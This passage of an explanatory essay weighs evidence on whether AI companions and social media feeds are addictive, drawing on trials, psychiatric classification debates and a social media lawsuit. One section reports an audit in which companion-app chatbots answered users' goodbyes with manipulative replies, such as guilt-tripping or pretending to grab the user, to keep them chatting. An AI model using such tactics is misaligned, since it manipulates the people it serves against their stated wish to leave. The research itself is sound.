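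The best-known trial is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more expressive one. They also varied whether the conversations were about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the user liked. The nine resulting groups had 981 people in all. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers had recruited 2,539.

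Participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the time of year could have had the same effect. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice version were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences were very small, and the advantages of voice diminished among the heaviest users.

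Comparing people with equal usage times also leaves out any harm the expressive voice did by increasing usage. People used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 minutes with text.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. This result sounds most like addiction, but it isn't experimental. Participants chose how long to stay beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to stay longer.

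The trial's other limitation is that participants used ChatGPT very little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. If researchers gave a thousand adults £1 a day to bet with for a month, they would probably find very little gambling disorder, but that wouldn't show that gambling is safe.

### Wanting more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

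The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal calculations, and randomly assigned each participant to one version. The coldest was formal and avoided any hint of a relationship, while the warmest joked, claimed feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. The trial therefore tests the effects of this difference in design rather than the effects of chatbots in general.

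At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version and weaker for the warmest, which seems to have put people off. The median model that companies released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified model to the version with the strongest effect.

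Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their wanting and liking had changed, and 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They describe this pattern as a signal that dependency is forming. Their comparison of warm and cold chatbots suggests that warmth explains only a small part of it. A warm chatbot led to about one more case for every 23 people, or some 4 percentage points, so most of those who showed the pattern would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The effect was larger and more worrying among people who also discussed emotional topics, with one extra case for every 11 people.

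"Wanting" here means sadness when conversations ended, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People also feel sad when a holiday ends, so this sadness alone doesn't show addiction. The trial didn't establish that anyone had tried to stop and failed, or had neglected other parts of life. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed British politics.

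At the end of the study, participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. If so many people feel they should say goodbye to a machine, a company can take advantage of the moment they say it.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

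Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' well-being, produced none, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to reply this way. The audit doesn't show whether the companies instructed their models to send manipulative replies or the models learned to in training.

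To test whether the replies keep people in the chat, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
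| Has one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The paper's summary reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The figure is that large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

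People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75 percent of people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a companion that had just pretended to grab them. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

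This is good evidence that a product's design can make people stay after they have decided to leave, which is a fair complaint against the product whether or not anyone becomes addicted. It is weak evidence of addiction, because a shop assistant who keeps talking to a departing customer has the same effect. The experiment covered one conversation with an AI companion that was new to participants, so it can't show whether such delays add up over months or whether established users learn to ignore attempts to keep them talking.

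### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from existing users avoids some of the problems of giving it to new ones, because existing users have already formed any habits they will form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

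Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. This is a small effect, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. It lasted at least two weeks after people could use AI again. The group also met more people in person and felt better supported.

Of these participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3 percent of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not companion users. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. AI may therefore make people lonelier even if they form no bond with it, by removing reasons to ask one another for help. Online shopping can also make people lonelier if they used to chat with a shopkeeper, but we don't call that effect addiction.

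The trial also tests for withdrawal, since the participants were regular users who had to stop. Their emotional state did not change detectably compared with the other group's. If withdrawal were common among ordinary users, they should have felt worse. However, an average over two weeks could hide a bad first few days. More importantly, the researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found stopping hardest.

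Of the 263 people in the two-week group who reached the end, 49 had used AI at some point against the rules. The researchers don't say why, and needing help with a work deadline is as plausible as craving. In the two-week group, 86 percent of people completed the final survey, compared with only 74 percent in the one-day group. That difference weakens the comparison, even though people were assigned to the groups at random.

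### Paying people to leave a feed

Zhao and colleagues modelled their trial on earlier experiments with social media, which have been much larger. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid more than 35,000 Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), they report that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for the full six weeks and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. Either effect would move an average person up by about two percentile points.

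So the average user is slightly better off without these feeds, at least during an election campaign. But someone who leaves alone also misses what friends are posting. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this loss among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). In figures first released in 2023, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram. If the other students at their university would leave too, they were instead willing to pay an average of $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram.

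Many students therefore used a product that they wished didn't exist. They used it because everyone else did, and would happily have stopped if the others had. This resembles addiction in that people keep doing something they say they would be better off without, but gambling disorder isn't driven by a fear of being the only one among one's friends who doesn't bet.

Other experiments test whether people use feeds more than they intend, a problem closer to addiction. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them to cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they ended. Use today therefore seems to increase use tomorrow, which economists call a habit.

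They also gave some participants an app for setting daily limits on their future use. They got no reward for using it, yet people who had the app used their phones 22 minutes a day less. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such limits. The researchers combined the two results in a mathematical model and estimated that 31 percent of social media use was due to self-control problems.

The 31 percent figure is the best available estimate of how much use people would themselves prefer to avoid. It is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that 31 percent of users are addicted. It suggests that mild loss of control is widespread on feeds, but a diagnosis of gambling disorder requires much more than that.

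None of these experiments separates the algorithm's effect from that of the rest of the product. Andrew Guess and colleagues isolated it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 US election, they replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the algorithm does hold people's attention. But the researchers mainly studied political effects and did not test whether the algorithm also made anyone lose control of their use.

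### Grief and withdrawal

Companies have twice accidentally run something like an experiment by suddenly taking away a chatbot that people were attached to. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app, and many users found that a companion they considered a partner now rejected their advances. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

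Vasiliu likened Replika users' grief to withdrawal, and the reaction to losing GPT-4o could be described the same way. But in both cases users could continue the activity. Replika users could still talk to Replika at any hour, and ChatGPT users had a newer model that would talk about anything the old one had. A person in withdrawal from heroin gets relief from methadone, another opioid, and a gambler who is restless because his usual casino has closed can go to a different one. Users who mourned GPT-4o had a substitute and didn't want it, which is how people react to losing a particular person, such as a spouse.

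Grief and withdrawal can both bring sadness, preoccupation and poor sleep, and both end if the lost thing comes back, so the relief of users who got GPT-4o back doesn't show which they had. A person can also be both attached to a companion and unable to control how much they use it. A better test would follow people who choose to take a break from a companion, knowing they can return to it unchanged. They would have nothing to mourn, so if they became restless and irritable, and using any other chatbot relieved these symptoms, withdrawal would be the better explanation.

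People can also be dependent without being unhappy. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on chatbots and loneliness, describes research that found a group of "satisfied dependents", companion users who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Such people may feel no distress until a company changes the product. Companies therefore have a reason to warn users about changes and let them prepare, even if nobody is addicted.

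### A small number of heavy users

Emotional use of chatbots is concentrated in a small share of users. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33 percent had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

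Phang and colleagues found the same concentration even among very heavy users. They used software to look for categories of emotional content, such as pet names or requests for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 people who had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. For most of these people, the software almost never detected most of the categories. Emotional content appeared regularly in the conversations of the top tenth, and in more than half of the conversations of a few people. Over the following weeks, most users' emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. If tolerance were typical, most users' emotional use should have increased.

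In the 28-day trial, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT the most reported the clearest increases in dependence and problematic use, and the clearest decline in socialising. The most common condition among them was the expressive voice with no set topic, which most resembles an ordinary companion app. This fits the idea that some designs lead a few people to become heavily involved, though the people most inclined to become dependent may also have chosen to spend the most time using ChatGPT.

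When harm is this concentrated, it may barely change the average. Suppose a chatbot made 1 percent of its users lonelier by one standard deviation, a large effect, and had no effect on anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, more than four times as many as Allcott and colleagues had in all. About 1 percent of people have gambling disorder, so trials of one or two thousand ordinary adults can't rule out an equally common addiction to AI companions. Researchers would learn more by recruiting people who have tried and failed to give up a companion, and randomly assigning some of them to get help with stopping.

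## The dispute among psychiatrists over what counts as an addiction

Psychiatrists disagree about what an addiction is, so better experiments alone won't settle whether AI companions or feeds are addictive. Much of the current argument over chatbots repeats the one they had over gambling before 2013.

### Arguments for and against moving gambling

When Petry weighed the case in 2006, most of the advantages she listed were practical. Besides more screening and research money, she thought a shared category might extend treatment in drug clinics to gamblers. It might also lower the threshold for diagnosis, or add a milder diagnosis such as "gambling abuse" for people with fewer symptoms. Her precedent was nicotine dependence, a diagnosis that encouraged doctors to treat smokers. She counted that treatment among the most cost-effective and life-saving in health care.

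She noted the objection to the move that gamblers take no substance, though she thought it might be artificial. A more substantial difference is that drug users often feel much better once acute withdrawal has passed, while gamblers still have their debts after they stop. Chasing losses also has no direct parallel among drug users, and some drugs, unlike gambling, damage the body directly.

Petry also worried that gamblers might resent the stigma of addiction, feel out of place in group sessions with drug users and leave treatment early. Many clinics would have too few gamblers for a separate group. She feared, too, that addiction could become a catch-all category. Over two thirds of Americans were overweight, and she asked whether that meant most Americans were addicted to food.

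Twenty years later, her hopes and fears have both proved partly right. According to *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, people attach stigma to behavioural addictions, though less than to drug addictions. Even with the new chapter, only about 10 percent of people with gambling disorder ever get treatment, although the share might have been lower without it.

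The Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza gave the best answer to the objection that gamblers take no drug. In *Should addictive disorders include non-substance-related conditions?* (Potenza, 2006), he pointed out that a patient who takes a beta-blocker for high blood pressure can develop tolerance and have withdrawal symptoms. Nobody would call this patient an addict, because he doesn't wreck his life to get the pills. Potenza described the core of addiction as craving or compulsion before the act, impaired control over it, and carrying on despite the harm, all of which a person can have without taking a drug.

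Even so, Potenza wanted more research before gambling was moved in the manual. Most studies had looked at white men, and so little research existed on kleptomania and the other impulse-control disorders that he asked whether gambling should move alone or with the whole group. Psychiatrists had also suggested other places for it. He thought obsessive-compulsive disorder was a poor match, since problem gamblers in one survey were no more likely than other people to have it. Depression was a better match, because it often accompanies gambling problems and shares some genetic risk with them.

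The DSM-5 work group moved only gambling into the chapter on addictions. By then, there was fairly strong evidence that problem gambling resembled drug addiction clinically. The evidence for a biological resemblance was patchier, since gamblers don't seem to have the shortage of dopamine receptors that many drug users have. Gambling is therefore a better precedent for classing an activity as an addiction by its symptoms and harms than by a proven brain mechanism.

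### Rules for keeping ordinary life out

Once the manual had accepted one addiction without a drug, it was hard to say where to stop. Researchers have written about addictions to tanning, to Argentine tango and to watching videos of other people eating. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, proposed a definition that centred on significant and lasting impairment. They added four exclusions. A behaviour would not count as an addiction if:

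- another disorder, such as depression, explains it better;
- the harm comes from a willing choice, such as high-level sport;
- the person is intensely absorbed for a time, but without significant impairment or distress;
- the person is using the behaviour to cope.

Griffiths, whose six components are the basis of most chatbot scales, replied that under these rules most drug users would not count as addicted either. In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), he points out that many people with alcohol problems drink to cope or have an underlying disorder, and that they all chose to start drinking. The rule on coping also conflicts with the DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder, where gambling when distressed counts towards the diagnosis.

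The critics, Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017), made a concession on coping in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*. They narrowed the exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. They kept the exclusion for willing choices, arguing that someone who has lost control is no longer choosing.

Under the revised rule, a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening in the months after her husband's death has no addiction, however many hours she spends on it. She may have one if she is still doing it five years later and has lost her job because of it. The exclusion for other disorders is harder to apply. In the study that followed Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression came before dependence on AI, so a strict reading might exclude many of the users in most trouble. The DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder require clinicians to rule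 out only a manic episode, so dismissing chatbot addiction because the user was already depressed applies a stricter standard than the one for gambling.

Griffiths counts a behaviour as an addiction only if it has all six of his components. He says most questionnaires based on his list use lower cut-offs and so exaggerate how common behavioural addictions are. In Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?* (2026), he says very few people would meet all six for shopping or gaming. Chatbot users might not meet all six either, because Shen and colleagues did not find the usual pattern of tolerance in users' Reddit posts.

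Yet even the full list can cover odd cases. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found that people who overuse decongestant sprays fitted Griffiths's definition. But these sprays can leave the nose more blocked than before, and that blockage is enough to explain why people keep using them.

Billieux and his co-authors doubt that tolerance and withdrawal mean much when no drug is involved. They suspect that researchers are using these terms for a wish to do more of something and a reluctance to give it up. Griffiths answers that dropping the two symptoms would class more everyday hobbies as addictions, so each side thinks the other makes addiction too easy to diagnose.

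If psychiatrists require tolerance and withdrawal, most of the AI companion cases that researchers have described so far would probably not qualify as addiction, because the evidence for tolerance is weak and what looks like withdrawal may be grief. If loss of control and serious harm are enough, some of the people who posted on Reddit would probably qualify.

Addiction is also harder to identify in children, because children of the same age differ a good deal in self-control. Billieux and his co-authors want clinicians to find out whether a child can't control the behaviour or is making a choice that makes sense to the child. A bullied 13-year-old who prefers a chatbot to her classmates may be making such a choice.

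### Gaming and compulsive sexual behaviour in ICD-11

In ICD-11, the World Health Organization grouped gaming disorder with the addictions but compulsive sexual behaviour disorder with the impulse-control disorders, although the two conditions are rather similar. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued or escalating gaming despite harm. The gaming must also cause significant impairment.

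These guidelines fit some sexual behaviour well. Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2020), in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, suggest that replacing "gaming" with "pornography use" might be enough to adapt them. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* finds that ICD-11's description of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder combines features of addiction with those of impulsive and compulsive disorders.

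The gaming decision was also contentious. *Video game addiction* (2017) called the proposed diagnosis premature because researchers had borrowed their approach from drug addiction, the condition did not seem stable, and the impairment might be slight.

The *Concordance* review gives some support to critics of the split. It listed 75 factors linked to gambling disorder, such as personality traits, other psychiatric problems and cognitive test results, and checked how many had the same link to other conditions.

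| Condition | Factors with any data | Agreement with gambling, where data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming disorder | 69% | 99% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 100% | 92% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder | 48% | 90% |
| Binge eating disorder | 55% | 85% |
| Compulsive buying | 23% | 74% |
| Work addiction | 20% | 71% |
| Exercise addiction | 20% | 67% |

On this measure, compulsive sexual behaviour resembles gambling almost as closely as alcohol use disorder does. But the researchers did not also compare gambling with a condition that nobody considers an addiction, such as panic disorder. Many of the factors, including emotional difficulties and other psychiatric disorders, are common across psychiatric conditions, so panic disorder might have scored highly too. The researchers also found too few studies to compare impairment or response to treatment, which matter more to a diagnosis than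 most of the 75 factors. They left out social media addiction because they considered the term too broad.

"AI companion addiction" may be too broad as well. Petry remarked in 2006 that excessive internet use was often pornography viewing, which might be better understood as a sexual problem than as an internet addiction. Someone who spends every night on erotic roleplay with a chatbot may have a problem closer to compulsive sexual behaviour disorder than to gambling disorder. A user absorbed in an invented story may have more in common with a maladaptive daydreamer. Both could be using the same app, but ICD-11 might not group their problems together.

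### Three tests for a new addiction

ICD-11 also has a category for "other specified" addictive behaviours, but it doesn't say which behaviours belong there. Brand and colleagues wrote their paper to supply some tests. Their group included both Potenza and Billieux, a leading critic of new behavioural addictions, so the tests have support from more than one side of the dispute. A candidate should first fit the guidelines for gaming disorder, with the name of the activity changed, and then pass tests of:

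- **impairment:** several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, show that the behaviour itself seriously disrupts daily life;
- **theory:** theories of addiction explain the behaviour better than other theories do;
- **mechanism:** studies using different methods find the same psychological processes as in other addictions, and the same biological ones where anyone has looked.

A handful of studies with a new questionnaire would not be enough, and that describes a good deal of the research on chatbots.

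### Feeds

Brand and colleagues applied the tests to social networks and found weaker evidence of impairment than for pornography or shopping. Most studies had used participants who were easy to recruit and had inferred harm from questionnaire scores above a cut-off. Later research hasn't supplied the missing evidence. In the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram, the average benefits were small, which is compatible with serious harm to a few users but doesn't demonstrate it. Studies of people who seek treatment because of a feed would be more informative.

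On theory, the group noted that researchers widely explain heavy social media use as addiction. But the group's own test requires addiction to be the best explanation, not just a popular one. Fear of missing out, for instance, may better explain why some students used TikTok while wishing everyone would leave it. Addiction theories better explain why some people keep opening an app they no longer enjoy.

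The evidence on mechanism is mixed. Like people with other addictions, some heavy users of social networks react strongly to reminders of them, or have trouble looking away from those reminders or stopping a response. Other studies found that the frontal brain regions involved in self-control were working normally. Brand and colleagues thought that the main mechanisms were probably comparable with those of gaming disorder, but that researchers still had to test this directly.

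They concluded that a clinician could already use the "other specified" category for a patient whose poorly controlled use of social networks was the main source of suffering and impairment. They wanted more studies of patients before anyone decided whether the category was valid for social networks in general. This seems about right for feeds, although social networks also include private messages, which don't need an algorithm to select them.

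### AI companions

The evidence of impairment is weaker for companions. The accounts on Reddit describe real damage to people's lives, and Vasiliu's patient with five virtual lovers shows that such cases reach psychiatrists, but one patient and a collection of posts can't replace studies of people in treatment. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 20 recruited university or college students, and almost all relied on surveys. The number of these studies rose from three in 2023 to 21 in 2025, but more surveys of students won't supply the missing evidence from people in treatment.

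Researchers haven't agreed on a theory either. Dagnino and colleagues quote two 2025 papers, one calling AI dependency a recognised form of behavioural addiction and the other calling dependence generally less severe than addiction. Attachment is a serious rival explanation, because it explains both why users grieve when they lose a particular companion and why a chatbot that is always kind appeals to them.

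*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites one of a few results on mechanism, an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults sometimes found using AI tools more rewarding than money. But people also give up money for concert tickets, so the result shows only that the participants valued the tools.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer. One of the addiction theories that Brand and colleagues accept is that addicts come to want a drug more without liking it more, and some participants showed this pattern. But the chatbot's warmth explained little of it, and sadness at saying goodbye is a doubtful measure of craving.

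AI companions therefore don't yet pass any of the three tests. Researchers could settle the question of impairment within a few years by studying patients, but AI companions may never pass the theory test if people keep using them mostly out of attachment.

### Losing money and losing time

Impairment is also harder to judge for feeds and AI companions than for gambling because they mainly take time rather than money. Someone can lose years of savings in an evening, whereas the time they can lose in a day is limited. Debt also remains after the gambling stops. A gambler who quits with £20,000 of debt and repays £300 a month will need more than five years to clear it, even without interest. Someone who gives up a companion he used for three hours a day has those hours free the next day. But he can't get back the about 1,100 hours he spent on it over the past year, and a failed exam or a broken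 marriage may be as hard to repair as a debt.

Debt also gives gamblers a reason to keep gambling. Losing time to an app doesn't usually give people a reason to keep using it, but loneliness might. Someone who neglects his friends for a chatbot has fewer people to talk to, and so more reason to open the app. The year-long study by Folk and Dunn found some signs of this cycle, though not on its broader measure of social connection.

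Hours of use are a poorer measure of harm than debts. Losing £500 leaves almost anyone worse off, but how much harm an evening with a chatbot does depends on what the person would otherwise have done. According to *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions*, neither going online instead of doing the housework nor checking a phone instead of going to bed is a disorder. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* says that the same amount of AI companion use can be casual fun for one person and another's main way of managing distress.

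Three of the nine DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder are about money: betting larger amounts, chasing losses and relying on bailouts. ICD-11's guidelines for gaming don't mention money, so they are easier to extend to AI products that take up people's time but not their money. But the diagnosis then depends heavily on a clinician's judgement of how much the person's life has suffered. Potenza has stressed this for social media, saying that people can play games often without significant problems and that the same considerations should apply to social networks (Psychiatric News, 2024).

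### Is it too early for a chatbot diagnosis?

Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, thinks it is far too early to add chatbot diagnoses to either manual. In his commentary *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, September 2025), he explains that chatbots had been widely available for only three years and there were very few systematic studies. He would hold back both "chatbot addiction" and diagnoses such as chatbot-induced psychosis. For now, he wants clinicians to ask about chatbots whenever a patient develops new symptoms or old ones get worse. This is sensible because the question takes a minute and doesn't require deciding what an addiction is.

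The rest of the commentary is much less cautious. Frances compares AI companies to drug cartels and says that chatbot dependence is probably lifelong and hard to cure. He offers no evidence for this, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered a second survey a year later had stopped using the app. He also attributes users' anger at a new version of ChatGPT to withdrawal, without considering that they might have been mourning the old one.

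Some researchers already regard chatbot addiction as a distinct condition. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* calls it an emerging subtype of behavioural addiction. It argues that AI differs from the rest of the internet because users become dependent on a system that adapts to them and seems human. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, attribute chatbot addiction to personalised answers and emotional validation. They add that ChatGPT's usefulness can lead to over-reliance and compulsive use, which they liken to the tolerance and conflict of other addictions.

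Treuer and Incze (2026) discuss rarer and more serious cases in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. They propose that intensive chatbot use can work like an addiction and, in vulnerable people, reinforce false beliefs or contribute to psychotic symptoms.

These arguments give good reasons to study chatbots separately from other technology, but being unlike the rest of the internet doesn't make chatbots addictive. If anything, the more unusual their appeal is, the less the example of gambling supports calling them addictive. Growing reliance on a useful tool isn't necessarily tolerance. Psychosis would be a grave harm, but a chatbot could contribute to it without the user being addicted, just as alcohol can kill someone who rarely drinks.

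Critics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are therefore right that the evidence doesn't yet support a diagnosis. But until there is one, people with these problems may go from clinic to clinic without suitable help. ICD-11's "other specified" category could help them. If clinicians can use it for patients whose lives a social network has disrupted, they should also be able to use it for patients whose lives a chatbot has disrupted, without waiting for a committee to recognise a new disorder.

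### The next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association is still working out what its next manual should look like. In January 2026 it published five papers, described in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), that propose renaming the DSM the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and giving more weight to biology, patients' circumstances and how well they function in daily life. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) invited psychiatrists to comment on the framework. Neither announcement mentions gaming or social media.

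Griffiths is sure that the next edition will recognise gaming disorder in full, and expects it to be the only new behavioural addiction. He thinks people can be addicted to social media, but that most of the research is low quality and the situation may not change for 30 years. Nathan Carroll, a psychiatrist who wrote a guide to gaming disorder, is more open to adding others. He told Live Science that there was strong evidence for shopping addiction and some good evidence for social media addiction.

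Griffiths also thinks it makes no sense to classify something as a disorder without evidence that a treatment works. That standard would be hard to meet for chatbots. It may also be unfair, because researchers can test a treatment more easily once they agree on who has the condition, and doctors diagnose many diseases they can't cure.

The roadmap could make the decision less all-or-nothing. One of its papers suggests allowing diagnoses to be more or less specific, so a clinician might be able to record an addictive behaviour in general terms without the manual having to list each app or activity. But a manual that gave more weight to brain scans and genes would favour gambling and gaming over AI companions, because researchers have studied gambling and gaming in this way for years and have hardly begun to study AI companions.

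## Addiction as evidence in court

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, although the DSM lists no such addiction. The DSM has included gambling problems since 1980, but gamblers who sued casinos in American courts have mostly lost.

### The case of K.G.M.

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court documents and Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 by the time of the trial. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). She testified that she used social media "all day long" as a child, and said that her addiction had made her mental health problems worse. She also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial.

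Her case was a bellwether, a test case whose result helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* counts roughly 1,600 similar cases pending in California, plus more than 10,000 individual cases and about 800 claims by school districts nationwide.

K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked the design of the apps, especially endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. They had a legal reason to avoid the posts themselves, because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields internet companies from liability for what their users publish. The jurors therefore had to disregard the content she had watched and read. A girl made miserable by other girls' filtered photographs can't recover damages for the photographs, but she may be able to for a feed that kept her looking at them.

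Lawyers disagree about whether this distinction makes sense. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that it is "illusory", since choosing and arranging posts is part of publishing them. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the distinction is real. He compares a feed to a slot machine that is programmed with the player's favourite games, buzzes in his pocket when his friends start playing and spins again unless he stops it. The comparison fits notifications and autoplay well, but feed users, unlike slot machine players, don't bet money.

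### Which experts the jury could hear

Before the trial, the companies tried to exclude all eleven experts the plaintiffs in the California cases had hired to show that social media can harm young people. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court explained her decision in *Social Media Cases* (2025). A California judge decides only whether an expert's reasoning is sound enough for a jury to hear, and must not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies.

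Kuhl relied on an earlier case about a man who had breathed diesel exhaust at work and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded his son's experts because no study linked exhaust to that cancer. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't be barred from court because scientists haven't finished studying it. A court has to decide the case before it and can't wait for further study, as the DSM-5 work group could with gaming.

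This tolerance has limits. In another case that Kuhl discussed, the courts excluded the opinion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure on the strength of one trial, whose researchers had warned that the result might be a false positive. An expert who relied on a single month-long trial to blame an AI companion for addiction could have the same problem.

The companies also argued that the experts hadn't separated the effects of design from those of content. This is a good scientific objection, because the experiments on feeds didn't test whether the algorithm alone causes addiction. Kuhl replied that the companies couldn't be liable for harm from content, but could be liable if their negligent design was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury.

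Judge Kuhl let ten of the eleven experts testify. The test was whether the jury could hear their opinions, and many opinions that pass it are wrong. The ruling therefore didn't affirm the strength of the scientific evidence, although the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said it did, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). Kuhl also barred the experts from discussing the companies' intentions, as Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports.

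Other judges might be stricter. *Courts Must Stick To The Science On Digital Addiction Claims*, a Law360 article by lawyers who want close scrutiny of such claims, acknowledges that courts have differed on whether a condition's absence from the DSM is enough to exclude expert testimony about it.

### The argument over addiction

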